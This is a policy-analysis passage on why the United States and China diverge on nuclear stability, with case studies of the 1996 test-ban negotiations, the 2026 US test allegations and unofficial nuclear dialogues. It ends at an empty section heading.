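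On August 5, at a conference in Omaha, Colby did name China. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, he said, "so nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". Liang thinks this came close to recognizing mutual vulnerability. But Colby was arguing for more limited nuclear options, smaller strikes that a president might plausibly order in a regional war. A threat to destroy China is hard to believe if China can destroy American cities in return, and Colby thinks a threat proportionate to American interests would be more credible.

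American supporters of nuclear superiority object that a limited strike would be too dangerous unless the United States could also dominate any escalation that followed. The Arms Control Association (2026) also warns of uncontrolled escalation, but it considers relying on superiority as untested as any other approach. It thinks Colby's shift could weaken the case for a larger force of long-range weapons. But his emphasis on limited strikes is unlikely to reassure Beijing. In 2022, before he joined the administration, Colby co-wrote a report recommending plans for limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and defense industry. Chinese analysts distrust any strategy that uses nuclear weapons against a conventional attack, so they may care more about these plans than about his admission that neither side can dominate.

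Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) reports that Colby announced no change to official policy, and that the review of nuclear strategy behind his remarks will not be public. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, said the stated conditions for using nuclear weapons remained the same.

NBC News reported that the review would put less emphasis on damage limitation. That would bring Washington closer to accepting mutual vulnerability, but Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar quoted in Breaking Defense, said the United States was only postponing the problem of limiting damage from Russia and China at once. In January, the Center for Global Security Research (2026) still described damage limitation as part of American strategy. The administration has requested $17.5 billion for Golden Dome in fiscal year 2027,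 which is hard to reconcile with acceptance as Roberts defines it.

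## Three explanations of the divergence

Beijing wants Washington to accept mutual vulnerability, and Washington wants Beijing to accept limits and more openness. Scholars have offered three main explanations for why neither has persuaded the other. The first is that the two countries' arsenals are very unequal. The second is that they think differently about nuclear weapons and security in general. The third and most recent is that China's nuclear policy depends mainly on its domestic politics and on how its leaders judge American intentions.

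The three explanations differ on what might bring the two countries closer. If unequal power is the main cause, the disagreement should fade as the arsenals become more equal. If the cause is a different way of thinking, the disagreement would continue even at parity. If the cause is the Chinese leadership's view of the United States, agreement would depend more on political relations than on weapons.

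### Unequal power

A weaker state has little reason to accept rules that would make its weakness permanent. On this explanation, China takes the positions that any country with a small arsenal and a much stronger rival would take. A country that would lose a nuclear war gives up little by promising never to use nuclear weapons first. Secrecy protects a force that a first strike might destroy, and demanding that the larger arsenals shrink first places the burden on other countries. American positions likewise suit the stronger side. Li Bin comes close to this view in his essay for Brookings, where he calls the disparity between the arsenals the primary challenge to US–China stability.

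Other countries in a similar position made some of the same choices. Avery Goldstein's *Deterrence and Security in the 21st Century* (2000) compares China with Britain and France during the Cold War and identifies the constraints that shaped their strategies. None of the three could match a superpower's forces. French strategists spoke of deterrence "of the strong by the weak", meaning that a small force able to destroy some Soviet cities would make France not worth attacking. Mao reasoned in much the same way about a few bombs, although China's political system and military traditions differed from France's.

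Chinese planners have also changed their ideas when circumstances changed. Zhang writes that after the border clashes of 1969, the Chinese military proposed tactical nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion, even though Chinese leaders had usually seen no use for nuclear weapons on the battlefield. Zhang attributes the recent build-up to another such change, the emergence of the United States as China's main adversary.

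The Soviet Union became more interested in limits as it approached parity. In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a verified freeze on long-range missiles and bombers. The freeze would have preserved a large American lead in both, and Moscow refused. Talks on limits opened in November 1969, when the Soviet Union had roughly as many land-based intercontinental missiles as the United States. In 1974 the two governments agreed in principle on an equal ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each. Li observes in his introduction to Li and Zhao that their later reductions were also generally on equal terms. If China follows the same path, it will become interested in limits only when its arsenal is much closer to the American one.

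But Moscow accepted some rules while it was behind. In 1963 it signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. A weaker state may accept a rule that restricts the stronger side just as much. Unequal power explains well why China would oppose a freeze, but not why it gives so little notice of its missile tests, since it would give up almost nothing by providing fuller notice.

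A bigger problem for this explanation is that China has not become more willing to negotiate as the gap between the arsenals has narrowed. The gap has shrunk greatly since the mid-1980s, to about six to one, yet Beijing broke off official talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Supporters can answer that six to one is still far from parity, and that Moscow waited to negotiate until Soviet and American forces were nearly equal. They may be right, but nobody can test this until the Chinese arsenal is several times larger.

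### Different nuclear philosophies

In *Sunzi, the Military Classics, and the Chinese way of war by punishment*, Stevens (2026) uses "strategic culture" to mean the beliefs and habits, formed by shared experience, that determine which ends and means a country considers appropriate for its security. Li applied a similar idea to nuclear weapons in his introduction to Li and Zhao. He reasoned that if China differed from other nuclear powers only in its resources and security situation, it would build as many weapons as the United States and Russia once it could afford them, but if it thought differently, its policy would remain distinctive. Li accepted that military strength and security conditions mattered, but argued that each country had also developed its own nuclear philosophy over years of policymaking.

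American and Chinese analysts differ in what they count as a danger. According to Li, American analysts usually look for threats, meaning foreign enemies with both the capability and the intent to do harm. Chinese analysts look for "security challenges", meaning situations that could harm China whether or not anyone intends it. These may have domestic or non-military causes. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both security against attack and safety from accidents.

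The two approaches led to a misunderstanding when the George W. Bush administration considered developing a nuclear weapon to destroy underground bunkers. Americans saw it as a small research project aimed at countries that might acquire nuclear weapons and unrelated to China. Chinese experts objected strongly that a nuclear weapon designed for the battlefield might weaken the international taboo against using nuclear weapons. Li thinks talks about missile defense went more smoothly because both sides could discuss it in terms of capabilities and intentions.

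Chinese and American scholars also use the word deterrence differently. American scholars distinguish deterrence, which uses a threat to stop an opponent from changing the existing situation, from compellence, which uses a threat to force the opponent to accept a change. The Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe* (威慑), can cover both. Li defends the broader usage with an example in which a country invades its neighbor with conventional forces, then threatens a nuclear attack if the neighbor tries to retake the land. Considered alone, the threat is an attempt to deter a counterattack, but considered together with the invasion, it is an attempt to compel the neighbor to give up territory.

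Taiwan presents the same difficulty. Washington would describe a nuclear threat against a Chinese invasion as deterrence, because it would preserve the status quo. Beijing considers Taiwan part of China, and would see the same threat as an attempt to make it accept the island's separation. Equal arsenals would not settle this disagreement. But it is partly about who owns Taiwan, so two governments with identical nuclear philosophies could have it too.

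Li also thinks parity matters more to Americans than to Chinese. He says about 100 surviving weapons are enough to deter a nuclear attack, and that the United States keeps many more mainly as a symbol of its leadership. That standard would still allow China to expand its arsenal. If China expected to lose 90% of its warheads in a first strike, it would need 1,000 for 100 to survive. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

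*Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao 2024) found no evidence in senior Chinese leaders' statements that they want parity. Xi reportedly spoke in 2012 of "asymmetric" ways to counterbalance a stronger enemy, and senior officers have repeated the idea. This fits Li's account, although China, with 620 warheads, would have little reason to announce it if it did want to match the United States' 3,700.

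### Whether Chinese strategic thought is distinctive

Chinese officials often make the broader claim that their country's traditions make it unusually peaceful, but the historical evidence for this is weak. *Cultural Realism* (Johnston 2020), first published in 1995, examined ancient Chinese military texts and the Ming dynasty's strategy against the Mongols from 1368 to 1644. Johnston tested whether the texts consistently ranked some strategies above others, then whether Ming officials shared those preferences and acted on them. He found a tradition that treated conflict as a normal part of relations between states and force as an effective way of dealing with it. He concluded that countries may differ in strategic culture less than proponents of the concept think.

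Stevens also rejects the peaceful reading of Sunzi's *Art of War*, famous for its advice to defeat an enemy without fighting. Most of the book is about fighting cleverly, and China's Academy of Military Sciences has counted 3,790 wars in the country's history. In *Realpolitik with Chinese Characteristics*, Ford (2016) likewise considers realism the key characteristic of Chinese strategic culture, whatever officials in Beijing claim.

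These findings count against any theory that ancient traditions explain China's nuclear restraint. They weaken Li's argument less, because it is mostly about habits that Chinese leaders and experts have formed since 1949. Johnston's study also poses a problem for the unequal-power explanation, because he traces hard-headed behavior to ideas more than to the balance of power.

The cultural explanation is weak mainly because Chinese ideas vary and can change quickly. Johnston (2023) describes several strategic cultures within China, including a militaristic one with a zero-sum view of conflict and a liberal one that relies on trade and international institutions. He adds that a country's strategic culture may change as people absorb new ideas or other groups gain power. Li himself uses the narrow American definition of strategic stability without difficulty, so the concept is hardly foreign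 to Chinese thought.

Zhao gives two examples of recent change in Chinese nuclear thinking. China used to criticize the combination of land, sea and air nuclear forces as a symbol of American and Soviet hegemony, but now advertises its own. Its strategists also long believed that a conventional war was very unlikely to turn nuclear, and that nobody could control a nuclear war once it began. They now appear to seriously doubt both beliefs, and to want ways of responding to a limited American nuclear attack over Taiwan. If Chinese nuclear thinking can change this much in about a decade while the disagreement with Washington continues, it is probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

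### Domestic politics and status

In his 2024 report, Zhao puts more weight on China's leaders. He calls the narrow meaning of strategic stability "nuclear stability" and the meaning he attributes to Chinese leaders "political stability". In his account, they believe a stable relationship requires above all that Washington accept the legitimacy of China's political system, coexist with it peacefully and respect China's "core interests". These include Communist Party rule, unification with Taiwan and economic development. Many Chinese nuclear experts have accepted the narrow definition, but Zhao says the political leaders never have. He argues that Xi expanded the arsenal mainly because he expected American hostility to grow and thought a stronger China could make Washington back off.

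Zhao does not think improvements in American weapons explain the build-up. The United States had improved its missile defenses and precision weapons gradually, while China began building three silo fields all at about the same time. China did not significantly expand its forces after Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, or after Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. This is fairly good evidence that technology was not the only cause.

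Zhao also considers silos a poor answer to missile defense. More maneuverable missiles, better decoys and launches from directions that American radars cover badly would be more cost-effective, and Russia, which has the same worry, chose to develop new delivery systems. But he accepts that large numbers of silos may help to prevent a disarming first strike. His argument therefore weakens the case that missile defense was the main motive, but not the case that China had a more general fear that its force would not survive.

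His other two reasons concern how people in China reacted. Shortly before foreign researchers revealed the silos, senior Chinese experts, including military ones, were arguing that China's deterrent remained largely credible. Zhao reports from private conversations that many still did not understand the military reason for the build-up. When the news came out, state media dismissed the silos as windmills, and officials later denied any significant expansion, when they could have justified it as a response to American weapons. This evidence is weaker because, as Zhao writes, secrecy had kept many experts away from nuclear planning, so their surprise does not show what the planners were thinking. China has also long used secrecy to protect its forces, which could explain the denials.

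### The evidence for a political motive

Zhao relies heavily on Chinese leaders' statements about nuclear weapons. Mao complained in 1964 that imperialist countries looked down on China because it had no atomic bombs. Deng said in 1988 that China would not have its international status without its nuclear weapons and satellites. Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao each wanted strategic missile or nuclear forces that matched China's standing as a great power, and in 2016 Xi called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of that standing. But the first four leaders kept the arsenal small, so concern for status alone cannot explain why it grew under Xi.

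Xi's own instructions are better evidence of a change.

| Date | What Xi did |
|---|---|
| December 2012 | Told missile force officers to build a "powerful" force, a word earlier leaders rarely used for this purpose |
| December 2015 | Made the missile force a full military service, the Rocket Force |
| 2016 | Told the Rocket Force to speed up its development |
| 2018 | Told navy officials that China's sea-based nuclear forces had to "massively develop" |
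| March 2021 | Told the military to "accelerate" its work on high-level strategic deterrence |
| October 2022 | Announced the goal of a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system" |

The word "accelerate" did not appear in the five-year plan the government had just drawn up. Zhao links the word to the rapid worsening of US–China relations in 2020 and 2021. In 2020 the Ministry of State Security reportedly warned the leadership that China faced its worst international environment since 1989 and should prepare for possible armed confrontation with the United States.

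Some of Zhao's other evidence is less direct. Sun Mingfu, a professor at the Rocket Force's command college, wrote that Xi had told missile officers in 2012 that nuclear weapons had a constant role in political, diplomatic and military struggles. Zhao points out that "political" comes first in that list, but the order of three words in a second-hand account is weak evidence.

Since the end of 2015, Chinese officials have increasingly described the Rocket Force's mission as "strategic counterbalance". Zhao takes this to mean using a stronger force to make the United States more cautious toward China in general, not only in a war. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* supports this reading, stating that strategic deterrence can sometimes achieve political goals directly. Silos also fit this explanation, because China can build them quickly and expects American satellites to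 detect them.

Zhao finds a precedent in China's first nuclear test, in 1964. Mao could have delayed it until China was closer to having a usable weapon, which would have shortened the period when an enemy might attack the program before China could retaliate. He chose to test early because he thought the main purpose of nuclear weapons was to "scare people".

Domestic politics then removed some of the old restraints. Mao and Deng had ordered the military to keep the nuclear force modest, and senior weapons scientists with access to the leadership had often favored arms control. Under Xi, experts who question a policy risk appearing disloyal, while the armed services and weapons manufacturers have more to gain from expansion. Some senior civilian experts doubted that large silo fields were wise, especially if each missile carried several warheads, but the military's view prevailed. Zhao suspects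 that the Rocket Force's new slogans about winning wars may be more a display of loyalty to Xi than a worked-out doctrine.

### Perception gaps

In his 2026 paper *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao gives more attention to mistakes on both sides. He attributes the nuclear rivalry more to widening gaps in perception than to deliberate strategy. Each government sees its own forces as a response to the other's and often does not realize how threatening they look to others. Zhao sees little prospect of arms control agreements soon and wants both governments to examine their assumptions about each other first.

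His 2024 report attributes the width of these gaps partly to China's control of information, which leads people in China and the West, including experts and leaders, to learn different facts about the same events. In private conversations, most Chinese security experts seemed to believe that the United States had conducted illegal biological weapons research in Ukraine and many other countries, and they took American denials as further proof of dishonesty. Experts who disagree this much about facts could accept the same definition of stability and still disagree about whether a particular American weapon threatens it.

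*Risks of Racing* (Tiedens 2026) reached a related conclusion, that domestic factors and long-standing distrust make Chinese and Russian threat perceptions relatively inelastic. If so, changes in American forces would affect Chinese policy less than the unequal-power explanation implies.

Zhang offers the main alternative to Zhao's account of the build-up. They agree on much of the chronology, but Zhang thinks China's leaders mainly wanted enough weapons for some to survive an American attack, while Zhao thinks they also wanted to change how Washington treated China in peacetime. The same silos could serve both purposes, and the Chinese records that might settle the question are secret.

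It is also unclear from Zhao's explanation how large an arsenal would satisfy Xi. Planners have no way to calculate how many warheads would earn American respect, though they can estimate how many would survive an attack. Zhao regards this as a flaw in Chinese policy, since a vague goal makes it hard to know when to stop building. The vagueness also makes his explanation hard to test, because almost any number of new weapons would be consistent with it.

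### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations are partly compatible, since a weaker country can also have its own ideas and a suspicious leader. They are easiest to tell apart where power and political relations would push China in different directions. Russia, like the United States, has a far larger arsenal than China, but it is a political partner, so China's agreements with Russia can help show whether unequal arsenals or political distrust matters more. China's capabilities are much closer to those of the United States in AI than in nuclear weapons, so the AI case can be used to test whether greater equality is enough for convergence. The other cases are the 1996 nuclear test ban, the unofficial nuclear talks, and the glossaries in which experts from both countries tried to agree on the meaning of nuclear terms.

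| Case | Unequal power | Strategic culture | Domestic politics and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | China rejects a ban that would preserve an American technical lead, or delays until it has the weapon designs it needs | China joins if the treaty fits its own ideas about disarmament and does not leave it technically behind | China joins if its leaders value the international approval and are willing to overrule the weapons program |
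| Unofficial talks | Chinese experts learn American concepts, but policy does not change while the arsenals remain so unequal | Misunderstandings are common and diminish slowly with long contact | Talks affect policy only if the participants have access to leaders, and suffer when political relations worsen |
| Shared glossaries | Experts can agree on definitions, but this has no effect on forces or limits | Experts struggle with words such as "deterrence", and later talks become easier if they succeed | Experts may agree, but leaders continue to use the terms for political purposes |
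| Agreements with Russia | China accepts promises and joint criticism of Washington, but not limits on numbers, because Russia's arsenal is also much larger | China signs texts based on its own ideas, and has trouble with Russian concepts that differ from them | China agrees to more with Russia than with the United States, and to more still as relations with Moscow improve |
| AI | China becomes readier to accept shared limits as it catches up | Disagreements about terms and dangers continue even at parity | Agreement depends on whether Beijing thinks Washington is trying to contain China, whatever the technical gap |

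## Whether China accepts binding limits: the 1996 test ban

On September 24, 1996, China became the second country, after the United States, to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions of any size and for any purpose. China had already joined treaties keeping nuclear weapons out of Antarctica, outer space and the seabed, but none restricted its arsenal. *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (Gill and Medeiros, 2000) calls the test ban the first multilateral agreement in which China accepted a verifiable cap on its weapons capabilities.

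China stopped after far fewer tests than either superpower. The usual counts are as follows.

| | Nuclear tests | Last declared test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | September 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | October 1990 |
| France | 210 | January 1996 |
| Britain | 45 | November 1991 |
| China | 45 | July 29, 1996 |

Weapons scientists use tests to find out whether a new warhead works and to collect data for computer models. Once testing stops, a country with data from 1,000 explosions can trust its models more than a country with data from 45. (Britain had tested no more often than China, but it had access to American data.) The ban therefore set the same rule for every country but preserved an American technical lead, so the unequal-power explanation predicts that China would reject or delay it.

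### Testing during the negotiations

The negotiations began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Zou Yunhua, a Chinese military officer on the delegation, recalls in *China and the CTBT Negotiations* that Beijing had promised three months earlier to work for a treaty by 1996. China then carried out six tests between June 1994 and July 1996, about twice its average pace. Some took place in July or August, outside its usual testing season, which Gill and Medeiros take as a possible sign of urgency.

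The other nuclear powers had stopped testing by 1992, although France resumed for a final series in 1995. At a conference on May 11, 1995, the members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed that nuclear powers should show "utmost restraint" on testing. China exploded a bomb of roughly 100 kilotons four days later. Johnson, who followed the test-ban negotiations in Geneva, reports in the history *Unfinished Business* (2009) that the Chinese military had planned the test for early May, during the conference. Diplomats from the other nuclear powers reportedly persuaded China to wait.

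Chinese officials disagreed over the treaty. Weapons scientists and many in the military said China was "not technically ready" to sign. They worried that American missile defenses would widen the gap between the two arsenals and wanted more tests to make sure China could still retaliate. The Foreign Ministry answered that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake. It also argued that the treaty would help keep the peace China needed for economic growth and would encourage the United States and Russia to disarm further. The leadership sided with the ministry and rejected the military's recommendation to continue testing.

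It is unclear when China's leaders decided to sign the test ban. Gill and Medeiros infer from official statements that by 1993 or earlier they had agreed in principle to sign, while Johnson thinks China had not definitely decided when it entered the talks. If Gill and Medeiros are right, foreign protests in 1995 and 1996 cannot explain why China chose to sign, though they may have affected when it stopped testing.

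### The bargaining in Geneva

China's most unusual demand was an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions, those set off for civilian uses such as excavation. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous country short of energy and minerals could not give up a promising technology forever. The United States and the Soviet Union had both tried and abandoned it. Nearly every other delegation opposed the exemption, mainly because the device used in a civilian explosion is essentially a bomb.

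China offered to reserve peaceful nuclear explosions for the recognized nuclear powers, under international monitoring. India, which had called its 1974 test peaceful, proposed also allowing them for any country that had already conducted one, which would have put India in the same category as China. In February 1996 Iran suggested allowing a peaceful explosion if four-fifths of the treaty's members approved. Several delegations were interested until campaigners pointed out that weapons laboratories could use the clause to justify further design work.

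On June 6, 1996, Sha said China could accept a "temporary ban" on peaceful nuclear explosions, and Canada then helped China draft a compromise. Under it, a conference reviewing the treaty, which may meet every ten years, can consider permitting these explosions, but only if every country present agrees. All the members must then agree to amend the treaty. China could say it had kept the option open, although any single member can block it.

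China also wanted to keep American intelligence out of the inspection system. The treaty set up an international network of seismic and other sensors, and provided for inspectors to visit the site of a suspected explosion. Washington wanted members to be able to request an inspection based on any information, including their own satellite images and intercepted messages. China wanted requests to be based only on data from the network. It said false American intelligence had harmed it before, and Sha accused Washington of appointing itself "world police".

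The American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, said his government would not sign the treaty without the right to use national intelligence. The final text lets countries use such intelligence if they obtained it in line with international law, which the negotiators understood to exclude espionage. China made a real concession in agreeing to this, because it had said in September 1995 that it would never accept inspections based on such data.

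China got more of what it wanted on the vote to approve an inspection. The chairman's draft required a simple majority of the 51-member Executive Council, or 26 votes. China wanted two-thirds, or 34, and Sha said China could not sign the draft as written. After direct talks with China, the Americans accepted 30, halfway between the two. To stop an inspection, China would need 22 members to withhold their support, instead of 26 under the American position or 18 under its own. But China had also wanted up to three weeks to consider and prepare for an inspection, and under the treaty, inspectors would reach the site within about a week of a request.

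China was most successful in negotiating the conditions for the treaty to take legal effect. Together with Russia and Britain, it insisted that all five recognized nuclear powers, plus India, Israel and Pakistan, join first. The final text requires ratification by 44 named countries. India had already announced that it would not sign, so the rule let a country outside the treaty keep it from taking effect.

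### Why China signed

China faced considerable foreign pressure. Japan suspended its grant aid after the May 1995 test, and Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan protested about pollution from the test site at Lop Nur, in western China. China described the testing moratorium it announced on July 29, 1996, as partly a response to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons. Refusing to sign the treaty would also have put China in a small minority. When the UN General Assembly approved the text in September, 158 countries voted in favor, and only India, Bhutan and Libya voted against.

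But China tested three more times after Japan cut its grants. The cut cost China relatively little, because most Japanese government funding came as loans, which continued. Some analysts think China canceled a test in autumn 1995 to avoid losing more aid. Pressure may therefore have affected the timing and number of tests, but it did not stop the series.

Another possible explanation is that China had nearly finished that test series. In early June 1996 it said it would stop after one more test, and soon afterward it dropped its main objections to the treaty. Gill and Medeiros think that China's demands to allow peaceful nuclear explosions and to set strict inspection rules had probably helped give the weapons program more time. The timing suggests a link, but the chairman had also produced a complete draft treaty at the end of May, with a deadline a month later, and any government that meant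 to sign would have started to compromise then.

China may also have needed the tests less than foreigners assumed. In 1999 it said that it had mastered neutron bomb design and warhead miniaturization on its own in the 1970s and 1980s. Beijing was answering a US congressional committee that had accused it of stealing American warhead designs, so it had a motive to exaggerate. Whether China developed the technology itself or stole it, having it would help explain why its leaders felt able to stop testing.

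The treaty was easier for China to accept because it would impose equal obligations, ending American testing too. As late as June 1995, American officials were considering an exemption for small explosions, and some in the Pentagon supported a limit of 500 tons. President Clinton dropped the idea in August and backed a complete ban. China also hoped the treaty would bind India, its regional rival, but India did not sign and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

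A final explanation is that Chinese specialists had learned to see arms control as useful. One of them, Zou, wrote as early as January 1994 that a test ban was "an inevitable development". They gave the Foreign Ministry expertise and probably helped it to argue its case. But the ministry created its arms control department only in 1997, after China had signed. Gill and Medeiros point out that Chinese officials justified the decision by national interest, not by a new belief in cooperative security. The specialists' learning is therefore a better explanation of how China negotiated than of why its leaders agreed.

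### What signing cost, and why neither country has ratified

The test ban hurt China mainly by taking away its surest way to prove new warhead designs. The treaty still let Chinese scientists use computer models and subcritical tests, which use nuclear material but do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. American laboratories had more money and better data for both. Johnson argues that the ban would probably freeze the differences among the nuclear powers, which would benefit the United States.

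The treaty does not limit the number of weapons, and China has carried out its recent build-up without announcing another test. A ceiling on warheads would have restricted the build-up much more.

The US Senate rejected the treaty 51 to 48 in October 1999. Opponents doubted that inspectors could catch cheating and that the United States could maintain reliable weapons without testing. No later president has submitted it to another vote, and the Trump administration opposes it.

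China has never publicly explained its delay in ratifying the treaty in any detail. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* records that China had not ratified but gives no reason. The usual explanation is that China is waiting for the United States to ratify first. If China went first, it would strengthen its commitment while the United States kept more freedom to test. The treaty would still not take effect, because India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it. Waiting also preserves China's option to test if the United States does.

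Until enough states ratify the treaty, no one can use the inspection rules that China and the United States argued over, but the sensor network is already operating. In October 2006, when the network was only 60 percent complete, 20 of its stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which had a low yield.

### The American allegations of 2026

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. He also accused China of preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). DiNanno said the Chinese military had hidden its testing by "decoupling". *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (Piotrowski, 2026) explains that decoupling means exploding the device inside a vessel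 in an underground cavity, which weakens the seismic waves and makes the explosion harder to detect or measure.

China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, first responded by accusing Washington of exaggerating the Chinese nuclear threat but did not directly address the charge, ThePrint reported. Five days later another ambassador, Li Song, denied it. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026), Li cited Robert Floyd, the head of the test ban organization in Vienna, who had said that its network detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test. *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations* (Zhou, 2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that Washington was inventing excuses to resume its own tests. President Trump had threatened in October 2025 to resume testing "on an equal basis".

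The public evidence is inconclusive. American officials say one of the network's main seismic stations picked up the signal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. This need not contradict Floyd, because a station can record a tremor too weak for analysts to identify its cause. As of February, no other government had confirmed the allegation.

CSIS examined satellite images of Lop Nur and found no conclusive evidence for or against the alleged underground nuclear blast, according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*. The images show new equipment areas, housing and at least one new tunnel, which China could use for full nuclear tests or subcritical ones.

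On September 30 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear blasts. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the allegations against China. The experiment suggests that American scientists still see room to improve detection of such tests, which is a reason for some caution about the 2020 claim.

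### The proposed site visits

American and Chinese officials have quietly discussed the allegations this year on the sidelines of multilateral meetings. CNN reported on October 6 that they had also considered visiting each other's nuclear sites. According to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), China raised the idea first, and the discussions covered US Department of Energy laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. The two countries' laboratories had exchanged visits in the 1990s. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported that Washington was willing to discuss visits to test sites, but that Trump and Xi had not discussed the idea at their September meeting.

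Guancha, a Chinese news site, stressed that the contacts were informal and that China still rejected three-way disarmament talks with the United States and Russia. Visits would fit China's preference for voluntary transparency, because the host would choose what to show and could cancel. Under the treaty, a vote by 30 members of the council could send inspectors to a site that China wanted to keep closed. A visit to the tunnels at Lop Nur might help explain what China is building there, but it probably could not show what happened in 2020.

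### Which explanation fits

The explanation based on domestic politics and status fits the test ban best. China's leaders overruled their weapons program largely to improve the country's international standing, which they were trying to repair after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Unequal power helps explain why China tested as much as it could before stopping, made inspections harder to approve and insisted on binding its rivals. The American allegations, if true, would also fit a government that cared more about its reputation for restraint than about restraint itself.

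Strategic culture explains China's decision to sign less well. Zou says signing followed from China's support for abolishing nuclear weapons and its no-first-use policy. But China signed without the treaty article it had proposed on security assurances, which are promises by nuclear powers not to attack countries without nuclear weapons. It also accepted the risk of falling behind technically, which many Chinese believe invites attack. Li writes that economic arguments commonly outweigh security ones in Chinese policy debates, a cultural habit that may have helped the Foreign Ministry.

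China's signing of the test ban shows that it can accept a limit on its weapons while its arsenal is much smaller than the American one. It is weaker evidence of convergence, because the two governments did not base the limit on a shared standard of stability. Washington mainly wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, while Beijing wanted international approval and a peaceful setting for economic growth. China's Foreign Ministry was also willing to argue against the military at the time. A similar proposal might have fewer defenders in Beijing now that questioning nuclear policy can look disloyal.

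## Whether dialogue changes positions: the unofficial nuclear talks

Chinese and American scientists were discussing arms control before the test-ban negotiations began. In the late 1980s, China's nuclear weapons institutes started sending researchers to international meetings, where they at first kept to technical subjects such as verification. In *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, Wheeler (2014) quotes Li Bin, a member of China's test-ban delegation, as crediting these contacts with giving Chinese scientists the confidence to discuss nuclear policy. American officials came to hope that unofficial talks would do much more, above all lead Beijing into official ones.

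### Laboratory visits and the Cox Report

A committee of the US National Academies has met with a group of Chinese arms control scientists since 1988. In 1991 China invited two Americans from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory to visit its nuclear weapons facilities. The US Departments of State and Energy then set up the lab-to-lab program of exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories, and the directors of the main American laboratories led delegations to China.

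Accusations of spying ended the program, though accounts differ on whether it stopped in 1998 or 1999. In May 1999 a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing classified information on seven American warheads. At about that time, Hu Side, who directed the organization that develops China's nuclear weapons, told a group of visiting American scientists over dinner that Washington had "seriously and probably permanently damaged" the exchanges. Chinese weapons scientists later said they would resume the program only if Washington formally acknowledged that the exchanges had been beneficial.

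In later talks, Chinese participants cited this episode as proof that technical cooperation can backfire when leaders do not trust each other. But American participants argued that small practical steps build confidence that eventually reaches the leaders.

From 1998 to 2016 the State Department also sponsored an arms control conference with Chinese experts, run by the Monterey Institute in California. In 2001 the American side had strategic stability removed from the agenda. In 2010 Washington proposed an official dialogue on strategic stability, but Beijing was reluctant.

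### How the track 1.5 series worked

The most important unofficial talks began in Beijing in April 2004. Donald Rumsfeld, President George W. Bush's defense secretary, wanted the two militaries to "demystify" themselves to each other. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works to counter weapons of mass destruction, paid for the meetings. Roberts (2020), in *Taking Stock*, counts 22 of them up to 2019, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. They cost the agency about $5 million, or roughly $230,000 each.

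Several American institutes, chiefly the Pacific Forum in Honolulu, organized the series over the years. The main Chinese host was the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, which Chinese military officers had founded. The first meeting had 29 participants, who presented formal papers and took questions. A decade later the Beijing meetings drew about 80. The Americans included serving officials and retired commanders of US nuclear forces, while China sent diplomats, weapons scientists and military officers. Officers from China's missile force began attending regularly around 2009. At first they sat along the back wall and rarely spoke, but later they joined the table and gave papers.

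The organizers asked that nobody be quoted by name. The Hawaii meetings were less formal, had more academics, and included tabletop exercises in which participants acted out an imaginary crisis.

The two sides spent much of the first four or five years reciting official positions and explaining their terms. Chinese participants did not accept that the two countries had a deterrence relationship. They preferred the term "counter-deterrence" for China's strategy, because the strategy made other countries' nuclear threats less credible.

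The discussions became franker around 2008. Chinese participants revealed that their leaders had just reviewed the no-first-use pledge and kept it. The leaders had also decided to address the weaknesses of China's small force by improving its quality first, because a large increase in numbers would contradict the country's "peaceful rise". Chinese experts disagreed in front of the Americans about whether deterrence required the ability to "rain thousands" of warheads on the United States, or only doubt about whether one might get through.

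The agenda then expanded to crises, cyber operations and weapons in space. The Chinese participants had at first vetoed a session on escalation because they thought nobody could control a nuclear war and saw little point in discussing how to manage one. They later agreed to exercises about fictitious countries, or about India and Pakistan.

The clearest correction of a dangerous belief concerned satellites. In *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, Santoro and Gromoll (2020) recall that Chinese participants suggested an attack on American satellites would calm a conflict, because US forces depended on them and would have to back down. When the Americans replied that such an attack would be highly escalatory and could even justify a nuclear response in some circumstances, the Chinese seemed incredulous.

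### Honolulu in 2011 and Beijing in 2015

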